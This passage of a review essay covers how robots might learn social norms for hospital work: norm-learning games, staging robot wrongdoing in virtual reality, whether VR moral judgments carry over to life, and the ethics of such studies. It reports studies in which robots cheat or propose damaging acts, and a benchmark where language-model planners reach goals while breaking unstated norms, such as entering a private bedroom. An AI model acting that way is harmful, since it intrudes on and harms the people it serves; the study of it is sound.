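- *Outcome predictability*: both players can soon tell who will go first. The measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the predicted probability of each of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision). It is 1.58 when they are equally likely, and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.
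- *Value alignment*: one player presses ahead and the other gives way. An angle describes each player's behavior, from 0° for caring only about oneself to 90° for caring only about the other. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
- *Advantage awareness*: the player who is closer, faster or has less to lose tends to go first.

They then wrote these principles into the instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small network to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They did the same for three other sets of instructions, and 24 new people played 18 games with each of the four agents. The agent with the norms compared with the others as follows:

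| Compared with | Combined score of both players | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent given only a description of the task | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| Agent told to infer the other player's intentions | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Pairs of people in the first experiment | 43% higher | 24% higher |
| Agent told to put avoiding collisions first | 12% higher | 11% higher |

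The 12% is the best guide to what the three principles add, because an agent can gain a great deal just by not crashing. A collision leaves the pair on −250, while a perfect game scores only 150. The norms helped without lowering the other player's score. People who played with this agent averaged 68 points, more than with any of the other three agents.

It is less clear whether the principles are social norms. The researchers looked for what distinguished high-scoring games, but did not ask players what they demanded of each other. If nobody minds when another player hesitates, predictability is a good strategy but not a norm.

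The study also gives a reason to let a learner see failures. When software agents played each other, those trained to copy human players never matched the agent with the norms. The agent trained on only the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues think this is because it never learned to recover when coordination broke down. A robot that watched only smooth encounters on a ward could have the same weakness.

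### What carries over from a game

One rule in that study shows how badly lessons from a game can transfer. The researchers told the agent to be bolder when it controlled the vehicle, because the vehicle loses fewer points in a collision. This is sensible in the game, but in a hospital corridor, a heavy robot following the same reasoning would press ahead because the frail patient has more to lose from a collision.

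The scoring probably influenced the human players too. Their pay depended on their rank, with the top player earning twice as much as the bottom one. Under those rules, people may race ahead even if they would wave a stranger across a real street. This could also have lowered the human scores that the AI agent beat.

People still notice norms when they play, though. *The impact of social norm violations on participants perception* (Dautenhahn, 2023) reports on a competitive scavenger hunt in which a robot cheated and made loud noises, and the players were well aware of the violations. But players may notice a bluff or a grab for the last piece and accept it, even if it would annoy them at home, so a robot shouldn't take their silence during a game as permission to do the same at home. Researchers have also tested how people make moral choices in virtual reality, where the stakes can seem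 much higher than in a board game.

The Norm Learning Game avoids some of these problems because it has no winner. The teacher only says what the robot should do. She may insist on courtesies she would skip on a busy shift, but this is useful because the robot needs to learn what people demand as well as what they do.

Virtual patients are a more serious limitation. A simulated Ms. Jones flinches only if a programmer made her flinch, so she can't reveal a discomfort the designers didn't already know about. A nurse who plays the game can supply what she has learned from real patients, but she may never have seen how they react to a robot.

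People who give feedback in a simulation may misunderstand how it works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, warn that if people are wrong about how the world works, a learning algorithm can treat their error as a preference. Suppose a nurse believes that the simulated robot can stop instantly. She might approve when it passes close to a patient, and the robot would wrongly learn that patients don't mind having it so near.

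Missing norms should therefore carry over best. The robot needs the chief physician's permission for a painkiller whether it learned this in a game or on the ward. Distances, volumes and waiting times are much less likely to transfer, because the right values depend on how real people react to a real machine. When updating these values, a designer could give corrections from the game less weight than corrections from patients.

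## Why stage wrongdoing in a virtual setting, and do people judge it there as they would in life?

When a robot that learns by watching never sees an action, the action may be forbidden or may just never have come up. How much the robot can learn from the absence depends on how often people would do the thing if they were free to. Suppose the robot watches 100 visits to patients and starts with even odds that an action is forbidden. If nurses were free to sit on the bed, they might do so in one visit out of 20, and the chance of never seeing it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The robot could then be more than 99% sure that sitting on the bed is forbidden. If nurses were free to open the bedside drawer, they might have a reason to in only one visit out of 200. The chance of never seeing that is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the robot's confidence in the prohibition rises only from 50% to 62%.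 (The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody ever breaks a rule.)

Watching people is even less useful for learning norms about actions that only a robot would take, such as blocking a doorway while recharging or filming a patient to update its map.

Waiting for someone to break the rule in real life is slow. If someone breaks it in one of every 1,000 visits and somebody visibly objects half the time, a robot that sees 30 visits a day will wait more than two months on average for its first objection. Waiting also means that someone goes through a real patient's drawer before the robot sees an objection.

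### Letting a simulated robot misbehave

A simulated robot can break rules on purpose. It can search Ms. Jones' drawer, walk in while she is washing or tell her falsely that the doctor has approved a second pill, and a teacher can correct it each time without harming a real patient. At 30 seconds a scene, one teacher could judge a hundred violations in 50 minutes. A designer can also show fifty nurses the same scene, then change one detail to find out when the prohibition no longer applies. For example, Ms. Jones might have asked the robot to fetch her glasses from the drawer.

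In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review of 29 papers, Pucci and Gagliardi list six reasons researchers give for using virtual reality (VR) in this field. Two are that VR allows experiments that would be unethical in real life and that it gives researchers control over the details.

The EthicsNet contest gives this idea only limited support. Its web page, HeroX's *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, asks for data mainly on pro-social behavior but says that including anti-social behavior is important too. The winning entry, described in the last section, doesn't propose staging wrongdoing, since its assistant would learn from everyday use.

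The argument from unseen prohibitions also shows only that people have to consider the violation, and a survey question or a line of text can prompt them to do that without VR. VR adds details that words leave out, such as how far the robot leans over the bed or how suddenly it appears. But as the last section explained, these details are the least likely to carry over from a simulation.

Researchers can use a real robot to study petty wrongs. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, only stretched its hand. People reacted strongly to all three violations, but only cheating made them talk to the robot more. For serious wrongs, a designer has to rely on descriptions or simulations, because no hospital would let a robot steal from patients to study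 their reactions.

### Pushing a man off a bridge

Most of the evidence on whether virtual judgments carry over to real life comes from studies that use two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Psychologists call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian", whatever the person's motive. In written versions, most people say they would pull the lever but wouldn't push the man.

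In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments on cases of the second kind. In the first, 40 students read the footbridge dilemma and 14 others in which someone has to use physical force on a victim. Twenty of them answered two questions about each dilemma by pressing keys. The other 20 held the handle of a robotic arm, which they pushed forward against a soft resistance to do the harm or pulled back to refuse. Everyone had eight seconds to respond.

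The students with the arm chose the harmful act in 54% of cases. Those with the keyboard called it morally acceptable in 33% of cases and said they would do it in 41%. The gap between 54% and 33% was statistically significant, and group membership accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers (η² = 0.20). The gap between 54% and 41% was not quite significant (p = 0.055, η² = 0.10).

The smaller gap is the fairer measure because it compares what people did with what they said they would do. The larger gap also reflects a difference in the questions asked. Both groups read the dilemmas as text and saw no victims, so this experiment tested the effect of answering with a movement of the arm. The group that answered this way also scored lower on a measure of honesty and humility, but the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result.

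The second experiment was closer to what people usually mean by VR. At a public event, 25 visitors put on a headset and stood on a virtual footbridge behind a large person. A heated silicone model of a human back stood in front of them. If they pushed the model hard enough, it fell and the virtual person went over the edge. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) pushed.

For comparison, the researchers used two groups of 30 from their earlier study. Of those who read the dilemma, 10% said they would push, while 63% of those who saw it in VR and used a joystick pushed. The realistic model body made no measurable difference compared with the joystick, although Pucci and Gagliardi write that touch reinforced the effect. That comparison is weak anyway, because the 25 visitors took part at a different time and place from the other groups.

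Francis and colleagues doubt that VR simply makes people more willing to act, whatever the action, because in another study people were less willing to risk their own lives for someone in VR than in a written scenario. They also note that they weren't trying to predict real-life behavior.

In that study, among the 20 students with the arm, those who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits tended to push with more power (a correlation of 0.51). A robot designer who treated a forceful response as a sign of a strong norm might be measuring the teacher's personality.

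### A lever and an interrogation

*Would you do it?* (Niforatos, Palma and colleagues, 2020) compared people's responses to moral dilemmas on paper and in VR. Each participant did both versions, and half started with paper while the other half started with VR. Thirty people faced the trolley problem and another 30 faced the "Mad Bomber" dilemma, in which a man has planted bombs and won't say where.

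The trolley problem came in five versions, with a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man on the side track. People pulled the lever in 115 of 150 decisions on paper (76.7%) and 123 of 150 in VR (82%). The published test statistic implies that only 12 decisions changed between the two media, 10 towards pulling the lever and 2 away from it. The other 92% stayed the same, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to teach with virtual scenes. The difference between the media was statistically significant, but the test assumes that all decisions are independent, and each person made several.

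The interrogation changed far more. In each of four linked scenes, people could leave, imprison or kill the suspect, or use one of several kinds of torture. The table shows the tactics whose use differed significantly.

| Tactic | Paper | VR |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological torture | 36% | 23% |
| Physical torture | 4% | 15% |
| A mixture of methods | 2% | 18% |

(The paper prints half these figures, apparently because it divides by the choices in both media together. Its separate results for men and women match the table.)

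The biggest change came in the third scene, where the bomber had escaped from prison and was plotting again. On paper, about 1 person in 30 chose physical torture or a mixture, compared with about 21 in 30 in VR.

Niforatos and colleagues think VR amplified a desire for revenge. They also acknowledge that people may have tried several methods out of curiosity. The format could matter too, because people in VR could try one method, see it fail and try another, whereas on paper they had to choose a mixture of methods in advance. Any of these explanations would make the data a poor guide to what people think is acceptable for an interrogator to do.

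The researchers nevertheless suggest using VR data to train AI systems in ethics, provided that developers detect and remove the bias towards revenge. Someone must then decide which answers are biases. The researchers would remove revenge but adapt the preference for sparing children to the local culture, and the data give developers no basis for treating the two differently.

### The wider pattern

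Pucci and Gagliardi find that people usually make more utilitarian choices in VR than on paper. These are some of the comparisons they report:

| Dilemma | People | Utilitarian on paper | Utilitarian in VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Footbridge, sober group in a study of alcohol | 16 | 25% | 75% |
| Footbridge, push by hand | 82 in the whole experiment | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge, study of people's reasons | 107 | 31% | 43% |
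| Trolley and footbridge combined | 60 | 18% | 36% |

The direction of the gap is consistent, but its size ranges from 12 to 50 percentage points, so a designer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Driving dilemmas are an exception. In two experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues, with 85 and 93 people, it made little difference whether people read a text or saw a lifelike scene, or whether they used a screen or a headset.

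Nobody has explained the gap well enough for a designer to predict it. One theory is that VR makes the victims more vivid, so people care more about the outcome and less about the act. But when Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the harm from doing nothing more vivid, people's choices didn't change. The evidence on emotion is contradictory. One trolley study linked stronger arousal to fewer utilitarian choices, another linked it to more, and a third found that people made utilitarian choices without any rise in arousal.

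Some choices people make in virtual settings may not be moral choices. In a driving simulator, Samuel and colleagues gave 32 drivers two seconds to avoid a group of five pedestrians. 43% steered away from the group when that meant hitting one person, and only 62.5% did when it meant hitting nobody. The rest of the drivers in the second case presumably failed to react in time, rather than thinking it was right to run over five people. A robot that learned from their steering would learn the wrong norm.

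Critics also doubt that these scenes feel real. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, the philosopher Ramirez objects that participants suddenly find themselves beside a railway with no reason to be there. In one study, participants hung above the tracks, faced eight dilemmas in quick succession and saw virtual bystanders stand motionless while others died. In both the original footbridge simulation and the 2017 version, a voice told people they could push the man, so the idea didn't come from them.

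Replication is difficult because nearly every team builds its own scene with its own equipment and controls. The footbridge result has held up across several variations, but few studies have checked whether people were choosing what they thought would make them look good. The review is not systematic and contains minor errors, such as listing the 2020 study as giving the paper and VR versions to different people.

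All these comparisons are between one kind of simulation and another, so they show that the medium can change the answer, but not which answer is closer to what people would do or accept in life. VR's closer resemblance to life is not enough reason to trust its results more, because people in a headset don't expect to be punished for pushing a virtual man off a bridge.

### The robot inherits the medium's answer

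Suppose a confused patient is walking towards the stairs and the robot could hold him back by the arm. Nurses who read about this might say that a robot must never grab a patient, while those who watch him approach the stairs in VR might want it to. A robot that learned from only one group would learn that group's answer as the ward's norm.

More teachers wouldn't resolve the difference between paper and VR. In the footbridge dilemma, 3 of 30 people were in favor on paper and 19 of 30 in VR. Applying the update with shrinking weights from the third section gives an uncertainty interval of [0.10, 0.13] for the paper group and [0.61, 0.65] for the VR group. Both intervals are narrow, and they are far apart. Each extra teacher would make the robot more confident in whichever answer its medium favors, because the interval reflects how many people answered, not how they were asked. Pooling the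 two groups gives [0.36, 0.38], which describes neither group.

The robot should therefore store the medium with each answer, just as it should store who gave an order. If the answers on paper and in VR agree, as they did for most of the decisions about the lever, the designer has some reason to trust the norm. If they disagree, the designer should ask the nurses why. The nurses may have noticed something in VR that the text left out, such as how close the patient was to the top step. If so, the two groups were judging different contexts, and the designer should add a row to the norm base. If the nurses noticed nothing new, the medium may have affected their judgment, and the robot should call a nurse until people on the ward have resolved the disagreement.

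### Choosing an act and judging a robot's act

In most of these experiments, people choose what to do themselves, whereas players of the Norm Learning Game judge what the robot does. The gap between responses on paper and in VR might be smaller for these players because they don't have to push anyone. It might also be larger, if seeing a machine handle a patient is more disturbing than reading about it.

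The closest evidence comes from a driving study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe. Benvegnù and colleagues had 15 people experience virtual accidents, both as drivers and as passengers in a self-driving car. As drivers, they were more aroused, felt worse and felt more responsible. This suggests that watching a machine act affects people less than acting themselves, but the reported comparison doesn't cover whether they thought the car had done the right thing.

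In another study in the review, by de Melo and colleagues, people decided how their self-driving car should act when either the driver or five pedestrians might get hurt. They were more willing to put the driver at risk when they believed that other drivers had made the same choice. People teaching a robot may likewise copy other teachers' corrections if they can see them, so a designer should collect each person's corrections separately.

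People judge real robots that misbehave in front of them. In the live scavenger hunt that Dautenhahn reports on, players thought worse of the robot because it cheated and made noise. But the experiment had no virtual version of the same robot for comparison.

In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) studied how observers morally judge people for how they treat robots. They tested the philosopher Sparrow's suggestion that we condemn cruelty to robots more than we praise kindness to them. Each of 146 people rated four short written scenes, which ranged across the sample from very bad to very good treatment of a robot. The results didn't confirm the asymmetry, but the test was weak because answers to the three questions about whether an act was permissible agreed poorly with each other (a reliability of 0.288, where 1 is perfect).

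The researchers drafted and tested the scenes in several rounds because readers didn't find the early versions extreme enough. Even in the final experiment, the intended severity of an act explained only about 43% of the variation in how permissible people thought it was. So a designer who stages a "serious" theft by a robot has to test first whether teachers find it serious.

Wang and colleagues used text because acts such as destroying a robot would be difficult and expensive to repeat for every participant. A simulation would also avoid that problem, but they didn't compare simulation with text.

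### A comparison that would settle it

A direct test would present the same robot act as a written description, a virtual scene or a live performance. Researchers would assign people from the ward to one of these forms at random and ask them all the same question, with the same answer options, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Half of each group would judge the robot's act, and the other half would decide what to do in the robot's place. This would separate the effect of the medium from the effect of having to choose, which the footbridge experiments mix together.

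The researchers would need about 170 people in each group, rather than the usual 20 or 30, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% disapproval.

The live version could include only mild wrongs, such as walking in without knocking, looking into a visitor's bag or lying about why a delivery was late. If virtual and live judgments matched for all of these, we could place some trust in virtual judgments of theft or assault. If the two differed more as the acts became more serious, virtual judgments would be least reliable for the serious acts that nobody can stage live.

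A hospital could also build one norm base from text and another from VR, then check which better predicts what patients object to once the robot is at work. Ethics committees would find this test easier to approve, since nobody would have to stage anything. But it would take longer, and patients would object rarely if the robot behaved well, leaving little data to compare.

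## Can a virtual test of unethical behaviour itself do harm?

A nurse who watches a simulated robot steal Ms. Jones' painkillers knows that no patient is in danger. Some researchers therefore see VR as a way around the ethical limits on real experiments. Ramirez and LaBarge (2018) object in *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality* that the person wearing the headset can still be harmed.

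### When an experience is "virtually real"

Their argument relies on two properties of a scene. "Perspectival fidelity" is how closely it matches what a person would see and hear from that spot, with a first-person view, natural height and depth, and no background music. "Context-realism" is how closely events follow the rules that the person believes govern the real world, including how people behave. The argument has four steps:

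1. VR can offer more perspectival fidelity than text, film or ordinary computer games, and can combine it with high context-realism.
2. A scene with both can produce a "virtually real" experience, meaning that people react at the time as though it were real, even if they know it isn't.
3. Such an experience can harm people in the way the real one would.
4. So if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it would also be wrong to put them through a virtually real version.

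Ramirez and LaBarge call the conclusion the Equivalence Principle.

To show that the medium matters, they use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's imaginary bus ride, on which mourners open a coffin and smash the corpse's face with hammers. A reader can stop imagining this, and someone watching a film or playing a computer game can look away from the screen, but someone in a headset who turns away sees more of the bus. By this reasoning, the text version of the Norm Learning Game is safer than the VR version. But people can take a headset off, so an experimenter can restore much of that escape by telling them to do so whenever they like.

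The second step has good support. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) adapted the 1960s experiments in which an authority figure told people to give a stranger what seemed to be painful electric shocks. The virtual victim was a blocky computer figure of a woman. When she stopped answering, one participant repeatedly called out "Hello?" and, apparently worried, told the experimenter. Many participants said afterwards that their own reactions had surprised them.

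The third step is the weakest, because a racing heart during a scene doesn't show that the scene did lasting damage. Ramirez and LaBarge think the best evidence for virtually real experiences may be that therapists can treat patients by exposing them to virtual versions of what they fear. This shows that a virtual scene can have a lasting effect, but the effect on these patients is beneficial.

The fourth step needs a qualification. Letting a robot steal a real patient's painkillers would be wrong mainly because the patient would be left in pain, and in a simulation no patient is. Under the principle, only the harm to the person watching should carry over to the simulation, and a good purpose can sometimes justify that harm. For example, instructors have used VR to train paramedics for mass-casualty incidents. Rodríguez López (2025) offers a reading of the principle that judges by consequences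 and restricts people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. On that reading, a nurse who knows what she will see should be free to watch the simulation.

Ramirez and LaBarge describe the principle as a rule of thumb for review boards and designers, and they don't want it to end VR research on difficult moral questions. They say that the more likely a scene is to feel real, the more justification it needs. This graded version is more useful than the flat prohibition in step 4. A scene in which a robot walks in without knocking would need almost no justification, while one in which it holds down a struggling patient would need a lot.

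### The reply from "Hit by the Virtual Trolley"

In a later paper, *Ethical Issues with Simulating the Bridge Problem in VR*, Ramirez and LaBarge (2020) take a stricter position on the footbridge dilemma, arguing that a faithful virtual version is practically impossible to make and that using one would be wrong even if it were possible. In *Hit by the Virtual Trolley*, Rueda (2022) identifies two reasons behind the second claim. The scene could traumatise people, and it could teach those who push the man to treat others as mere means.

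Rueda answers the first objection by pointing out that the milder lever version also upsets people. In one experiment, 15 of 365 participants did not finish because of distress or discomfort, and researchers excluded them. Anyone who accepts that experiment but objects to the footbridge version needs evidence that the footbridge version is worse, and there is none. Stress during a session also differs from trauma, which researchers could detect only by checking on participants afterwards.

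This is a strong reply to a total ban, but the lack of follow-up also means nobody has shown the scenes to be safe. Even if researchers had checked all 55 people in the two virtual footbridge groups described in the last section and found no trauma, the true rate could still be about 5%.

On the second objection, Rueda notes that over a third of participants in the larger study refused to push, and asks whether the experience made them better people. The objection also assumes that pushing is wrong, which the dilemma is supposed to leave open. Rueda adds that nobody has shown that the experience changes character in the long run, and suggests testing the same people later in a different dilemma.

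### A virtual bar, one week later

In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, published two years before Rueda's article, Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) had already done something similar with 60 men. Forty of them sat in a virtual bar as part of a group of men who harassed a woman sitting alone. Half of them then relived the scene as another man in the group, and the other half as the woman. The remaining 20 men saw only an empty bar.

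A week later, all 60 took part in a virtual version of the obedience experiment. The three men from the bar told them to give a woman a shock for each wrong answer, up to 20 shocks. After the ninth, she shouted to be let out. Almost everyone either stopped around that point or continued nearly to the end.

| Experience in the bar | Gave more than 12 shocks |
|---|---|
| Relived the scene as the woman | 7 of 20 |
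| Saw an empty bar | 10 of 20 |
| Relived the scene as another man | 14 of 20 |

The researchers' model gives a 96% probability that men who had taken the woman's place were more likely to stop early than those who had been another man. But the probability is only about 80% for each group's difference from the men who saw an empty bar. The study is therefore fair evidence that the viewpoint still mattered a week later, but weak evidence that taking the woman's place did good or that staying among the harassers did harm.

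The benefit may also be narrower than it sounds. The men who had taken the woman's place might have disobeyed because they recognised the three experimenters as their harassers. The experiment didn't measure how anyone treated real women.

It also shows that people differ in how real they find the same scene, since the men who stopped early found the shock scene much more believable than those who continued. A review board therefore can't fully predict from a script who will have a virtually real experience, and the people who feel it most strongly may be the ones who most need protection.

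The researchers had obtained ethical approval, but they had not expected so many shocks from the men who stayed in the harassing group. They asked those 20 men to come back and relive the bar scene as the woman, but only five could. Eleven participants answered a later email and none reported ill effects, though people who had a bad experience might be less inclined to answer. In *A Shocking Outcome in Virtual Reality*, one of the researchers concludes that such studies need even more ethical consideration. Ramirez (2019), in *Ecological and ethical issues in virtual reality research*, had already called the review standards for VR studies lax.

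A designer who wants to stage wrongdoing by a robot should therefore choose the teacher's role carefully. Nurses who steered the simulated robot through its violations would be closer to the position of the men who stayed in the group. It would be safer to let the nurses watch and correct the robot, and to show everyone the same proper ending.

### Robots that cheat and swear in the same room

Misbehaviour by a physical robot affects people too. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, people playing rock-paper-scissors with a robot reacted strongly when it misbehaved, but after the game only those whose robot had cheated were more likely to describe it as an agent. The abstract doesn't report whether anyone was still upset.

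Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust*, measured more of the after-effects in the scavenger hunt mentioned earlier. Participants with the norm-breaking robot reported significantly less trust, less enjoyment and more discomfort than a control group with a well-behaved robot.

Lower trust is reasonable when a robot is unreliable. But if a hospital stages thefts with the robot that will later deliver medication, its nurses may distrust it for something it did only because the designers made it do so. The staged scenes could use a robot that looks different, but people may judge that robot differently, especially if it is smaller or slower than the real one.

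### Could the robot teach its teachers?

What the robot says may also affect its teachers' own norms. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) studied robots that ask for clarification of an ambiguous order before checking whether the order is acceptable. Suppose someone says, "Punch the student," and the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" People usually ask only for information they need, so the question implies that the robot is willing to punch one of them, and if it then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

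In the first of two experiments, 60 people read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Then they read an exchange in which a person ordered the robot to "inspect" or "destroy" the computer, and the robot asked whether it should do this to the left one or the right one. Afterwards, they gave their ratings again. In the second experiment, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot, and "knock over" replaced "destroy".

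In both experiments, people who saw the destructive exchange became more tolerant of damage to the computers than those who saw the harmless one. In the video experiment, the difference was about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). People also became more inclined to think the robot considered the damage permissible.

These results don't prove that the robot's question changed people's minds. The two groups also heard different orders, and the person giving the destructive order might have had a good reason, such as a broken computer. Jackson acknowledges this and notes that the experiments relied on what people said, not what they did. Nobody measured how long the effect lasted.

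Jackson then changed the robot's software so that it checks every interpretation of an order before replying. If no interpretation is acceptable and feasible, the robot explains why it can't comply. If several are, it asks only about those. A further experiment indicated that the change reduced both problems, which is some evidence that the robot's reply matters as well as the person's order.

None of the participants in these experiments were teaching a robot, so applying the results to teaching is an inference. A robot that keeps proposing wrong actions may make them seem more acceptable to its teachers. Suppose a simulated robot asks a nurse a hundred questions like "Should I search the top drawer or the bottom one?" In the morning she calls searching a patient's drawer "forbidden", but by the afternoon she calls it only "unacceptable". On the illustrative scale from the second section,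 the norm has weakened from −0.96 to −0.66. The robot would store the weaker value, and the nurse might also be more tolerant of such searches when she returns to the ward.

Saying "no" to a hundred proposals might instead strengthen the nurse's view, whereas Jackson's participants saw nobody object to the damage. A designer could check for either effect by repeating the first few scenes at the end of the session and comparing her answers. If her judgments also softened for norms the robot had never broken, the cause may be tiredness rather than the robot's proposals.

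The robot could also phrase its proposals more carefully. If it says "I think I must not open this drawer. Is that right?", it doesn't suggest that it is willing to open the drawer. But this is a leading question, and a busy nurse may just agree.

### When someone reuses the recordings

A staged violation leaves a recording of a robot doing something wrong. If someone later uses the recording as an example of how to behave, the robot could learn to commit the violation. This danger is also an inference, but two of the algorithms described earlier show how it could happen.

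If an engineer using Hsiung and colleagues' method copied the actions without their negative scores and treated them as instructions, each action would count as praised, and the robot would learn to open the drawer from a lesson meant to stop it from doing so.

Scheutz and Little's agent is even more sensitive, because it infers an obligation only when all demonstrations agree. If 1,000 recordings show a robot knocking and someone adds one staged recording of it walking straight in, the agent stops treating knocking as obligatory and treats walking in as permitted.

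Each recording should therefore have a label, stored in the same file as the teacher's correction, that marks the violation as staged. A hospital could also delete the recordings once the robot has stored the norms, but then if a norm turned out to be wrong, nobody could check what the teacher had seen.

### Safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is to make the scene less immersive. Simple graphics may not be enough, since the blocky woman in the obedience experiment still upset people. Ramirez and LaBarge discuss a torture scene in the ordinary computer game *Grand Theft Auto V* that disturbed many players, although the game lets them kill bystanders throughout. The camera moves down behind the character, the on-screen displays disappear, and the victim screams and pleads, though the subject of torture alone may explain the reaction. A designer could leave out such features, but a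 nurse may need to see Ms. Jones flinch to judge how serious a violation is.

Watching from the side should also make the scene easier to bear, but the nurse can't see how the robot looks to someone lying in bed. The patient's viewpoint might teach her the most, though it would probably also be the most upsetting. The men who relived the bar scene from the woman's viewpoint described it with words like "harassed" and "nervous".

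Informed consent makes it harder to get spontaneous reactions. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) tried to balance the two by telling participants in advance that they would see how robots might go wrong, without revealing the story. This warning lets anxious people stay away, which is good for them but could bias a norm base. If the people who find a robot's intrusions most offensive don't take part, the robot will learn norms that are too weak.

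Letting participants stop early creates a similar gap in the data. In the harassment study, participants could end the shock scene immediately by calling the real experimenter's name. Rueda proposes letting people leave at any time without losing pay, and also paying them more for taking part. The higher payment needs that guarantee, because the fear of losing it could keep people in a scene they want to escape. A designer should record where each person stopped and, if they are willing, ask why, since a nurse who takes off the headset when the robot grabs a patient may object very strongly to what it did or may just feel sick.

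Debriefing has to wait until the researchers have their data. At the end of the harassment study, every participant met the virtual woman again, and she said she was fine and had felt no pain. Most seemed relieved. But this meeting came after the last questionnaire to avoid biasing the answers, so anyone upset by the bar scene had waited a week for it. Rueda also suggests a consultation with a psychologist and free treatment for anyone who needs it, which would make a small study much more expensive.

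### An inquiry instead of a violation

A designer can also skip the violation and begin with its aftermath. Webb and colleagues interviewed 22 people by video call, each of whom played the retired neighbour of a woman called Rose. A researcher told the story, showed drawings and asked what the participant would do. The neighbour finds Rose on the floor with her robot nearby. The robot has raised no alarm and says it can't connect to the internet. The next day, the building manager asks the neighbour what happened.

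None of the 22 participants showed signs of distress. The drawings were deliberately unrealistic and showed no gory injuries. Each interview took the researcher about an hour, including paperwork. Within four days, 25 people had signed up.

The method had drawbacks. A few people joked that they would find someone else to go to bingo with. The still pictures couldn't show the robot moving back and forth, and only two people suggested that it might have run into Rose. Some participants may also have tried to give the answers they thought the study wanted. Several went home to fetch their own robot before trying Rose's door. The researchers did not use automatic transcription, partly because the recordings might have become training data for the software.

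Webb and colleagues wanted to improve accident investigations and did not ask people for norms. A hospital could also ask each nurse what the robot should have done and how strongly she would insist on it. This should work well for norms that the robot lacks and that require it to act, such as raising an alarm when a patient falls. It would work less well for prohibitions that depend on how the robot moves, such as how closely it may lean over a bed. For those, the hospital would still have to show nurses the movement, but it could start with a robot that leans only slightly too close.

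## How well do current AI models pick up and apply norms?

Most of the learning methods described so far start with an empty or nearly empty norm base. A language model has already been trained on text about most human customs, so a hospital might hope to skip teaching it norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), language models predicted people's ratings of everyday behavior with smaller errors than nearly all the people who judged the same scenarios.

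But a model that predicts a population's average may still fail to predict what one ward or one family wants. Even for whole countries, models' accuracy is uneven. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' answers with ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected in 90 societies, and found that the models understated how much norms vary across cultures and got some of the differences wrong.

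Models also predict people's reactions to norm violations poorly. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people mostly preferred restraint when they saw someone break a norm, while the models predicted more punishment and intervention. Models with freely available weights overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%. A robot that predicts open anger could easily miss the disapproval of a nurse who says nothing.

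Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee acting on it. A robot has to notice that a familiar norm applies when nobody mentions it, obey stated rules, and work out unfamiliar rules from people's reactions. In tests from 2026, models were much better at obeying stated rules than at the other two.

### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

*NormAct*, published in June 2026, consists of 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. A model sees the scene from the robot's viewpoint, receives a goal and plans a list of actions, such as walking to an object or speaking to someone. The goal never mentions the social norm that applies. In one task, the robot is visiting a friend who asks it to find his ball, and the ball is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The model can have the robot walk in and take the ball, or ask first. The researchers checked that every scene had at least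 one solution that reached the goal and followed the norm.

The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each attempted every scene once. They reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 attempts but kept the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. About 70% of the attempts that reached the goal therefore broke the norm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

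The researchers then repeated every scene with two kinds of hint. One named a broad category ("Please respect others' privacy"), and the other stated the exact rule (don't enter someone's bedroom without permission). The category hint raised norm-keeping to 43.9% and the exact rule raised it to 63.8%, but the effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | No hint | Category | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
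| Leave a host's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Speak to someone who is in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back after cleaning | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the plate after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Join the back of a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The two scores of zero are partly due to when the tasks ended. The planner was told that it was hungry and wanted to eat the bread on the table, and it decided when the task was complete, within three rounds of planning. A planner that ate the bread and stopped therefore failed, although a person who did the same might be planning to wash up later. The bedroom result is more worrying because walking in can't be put right afterwards.

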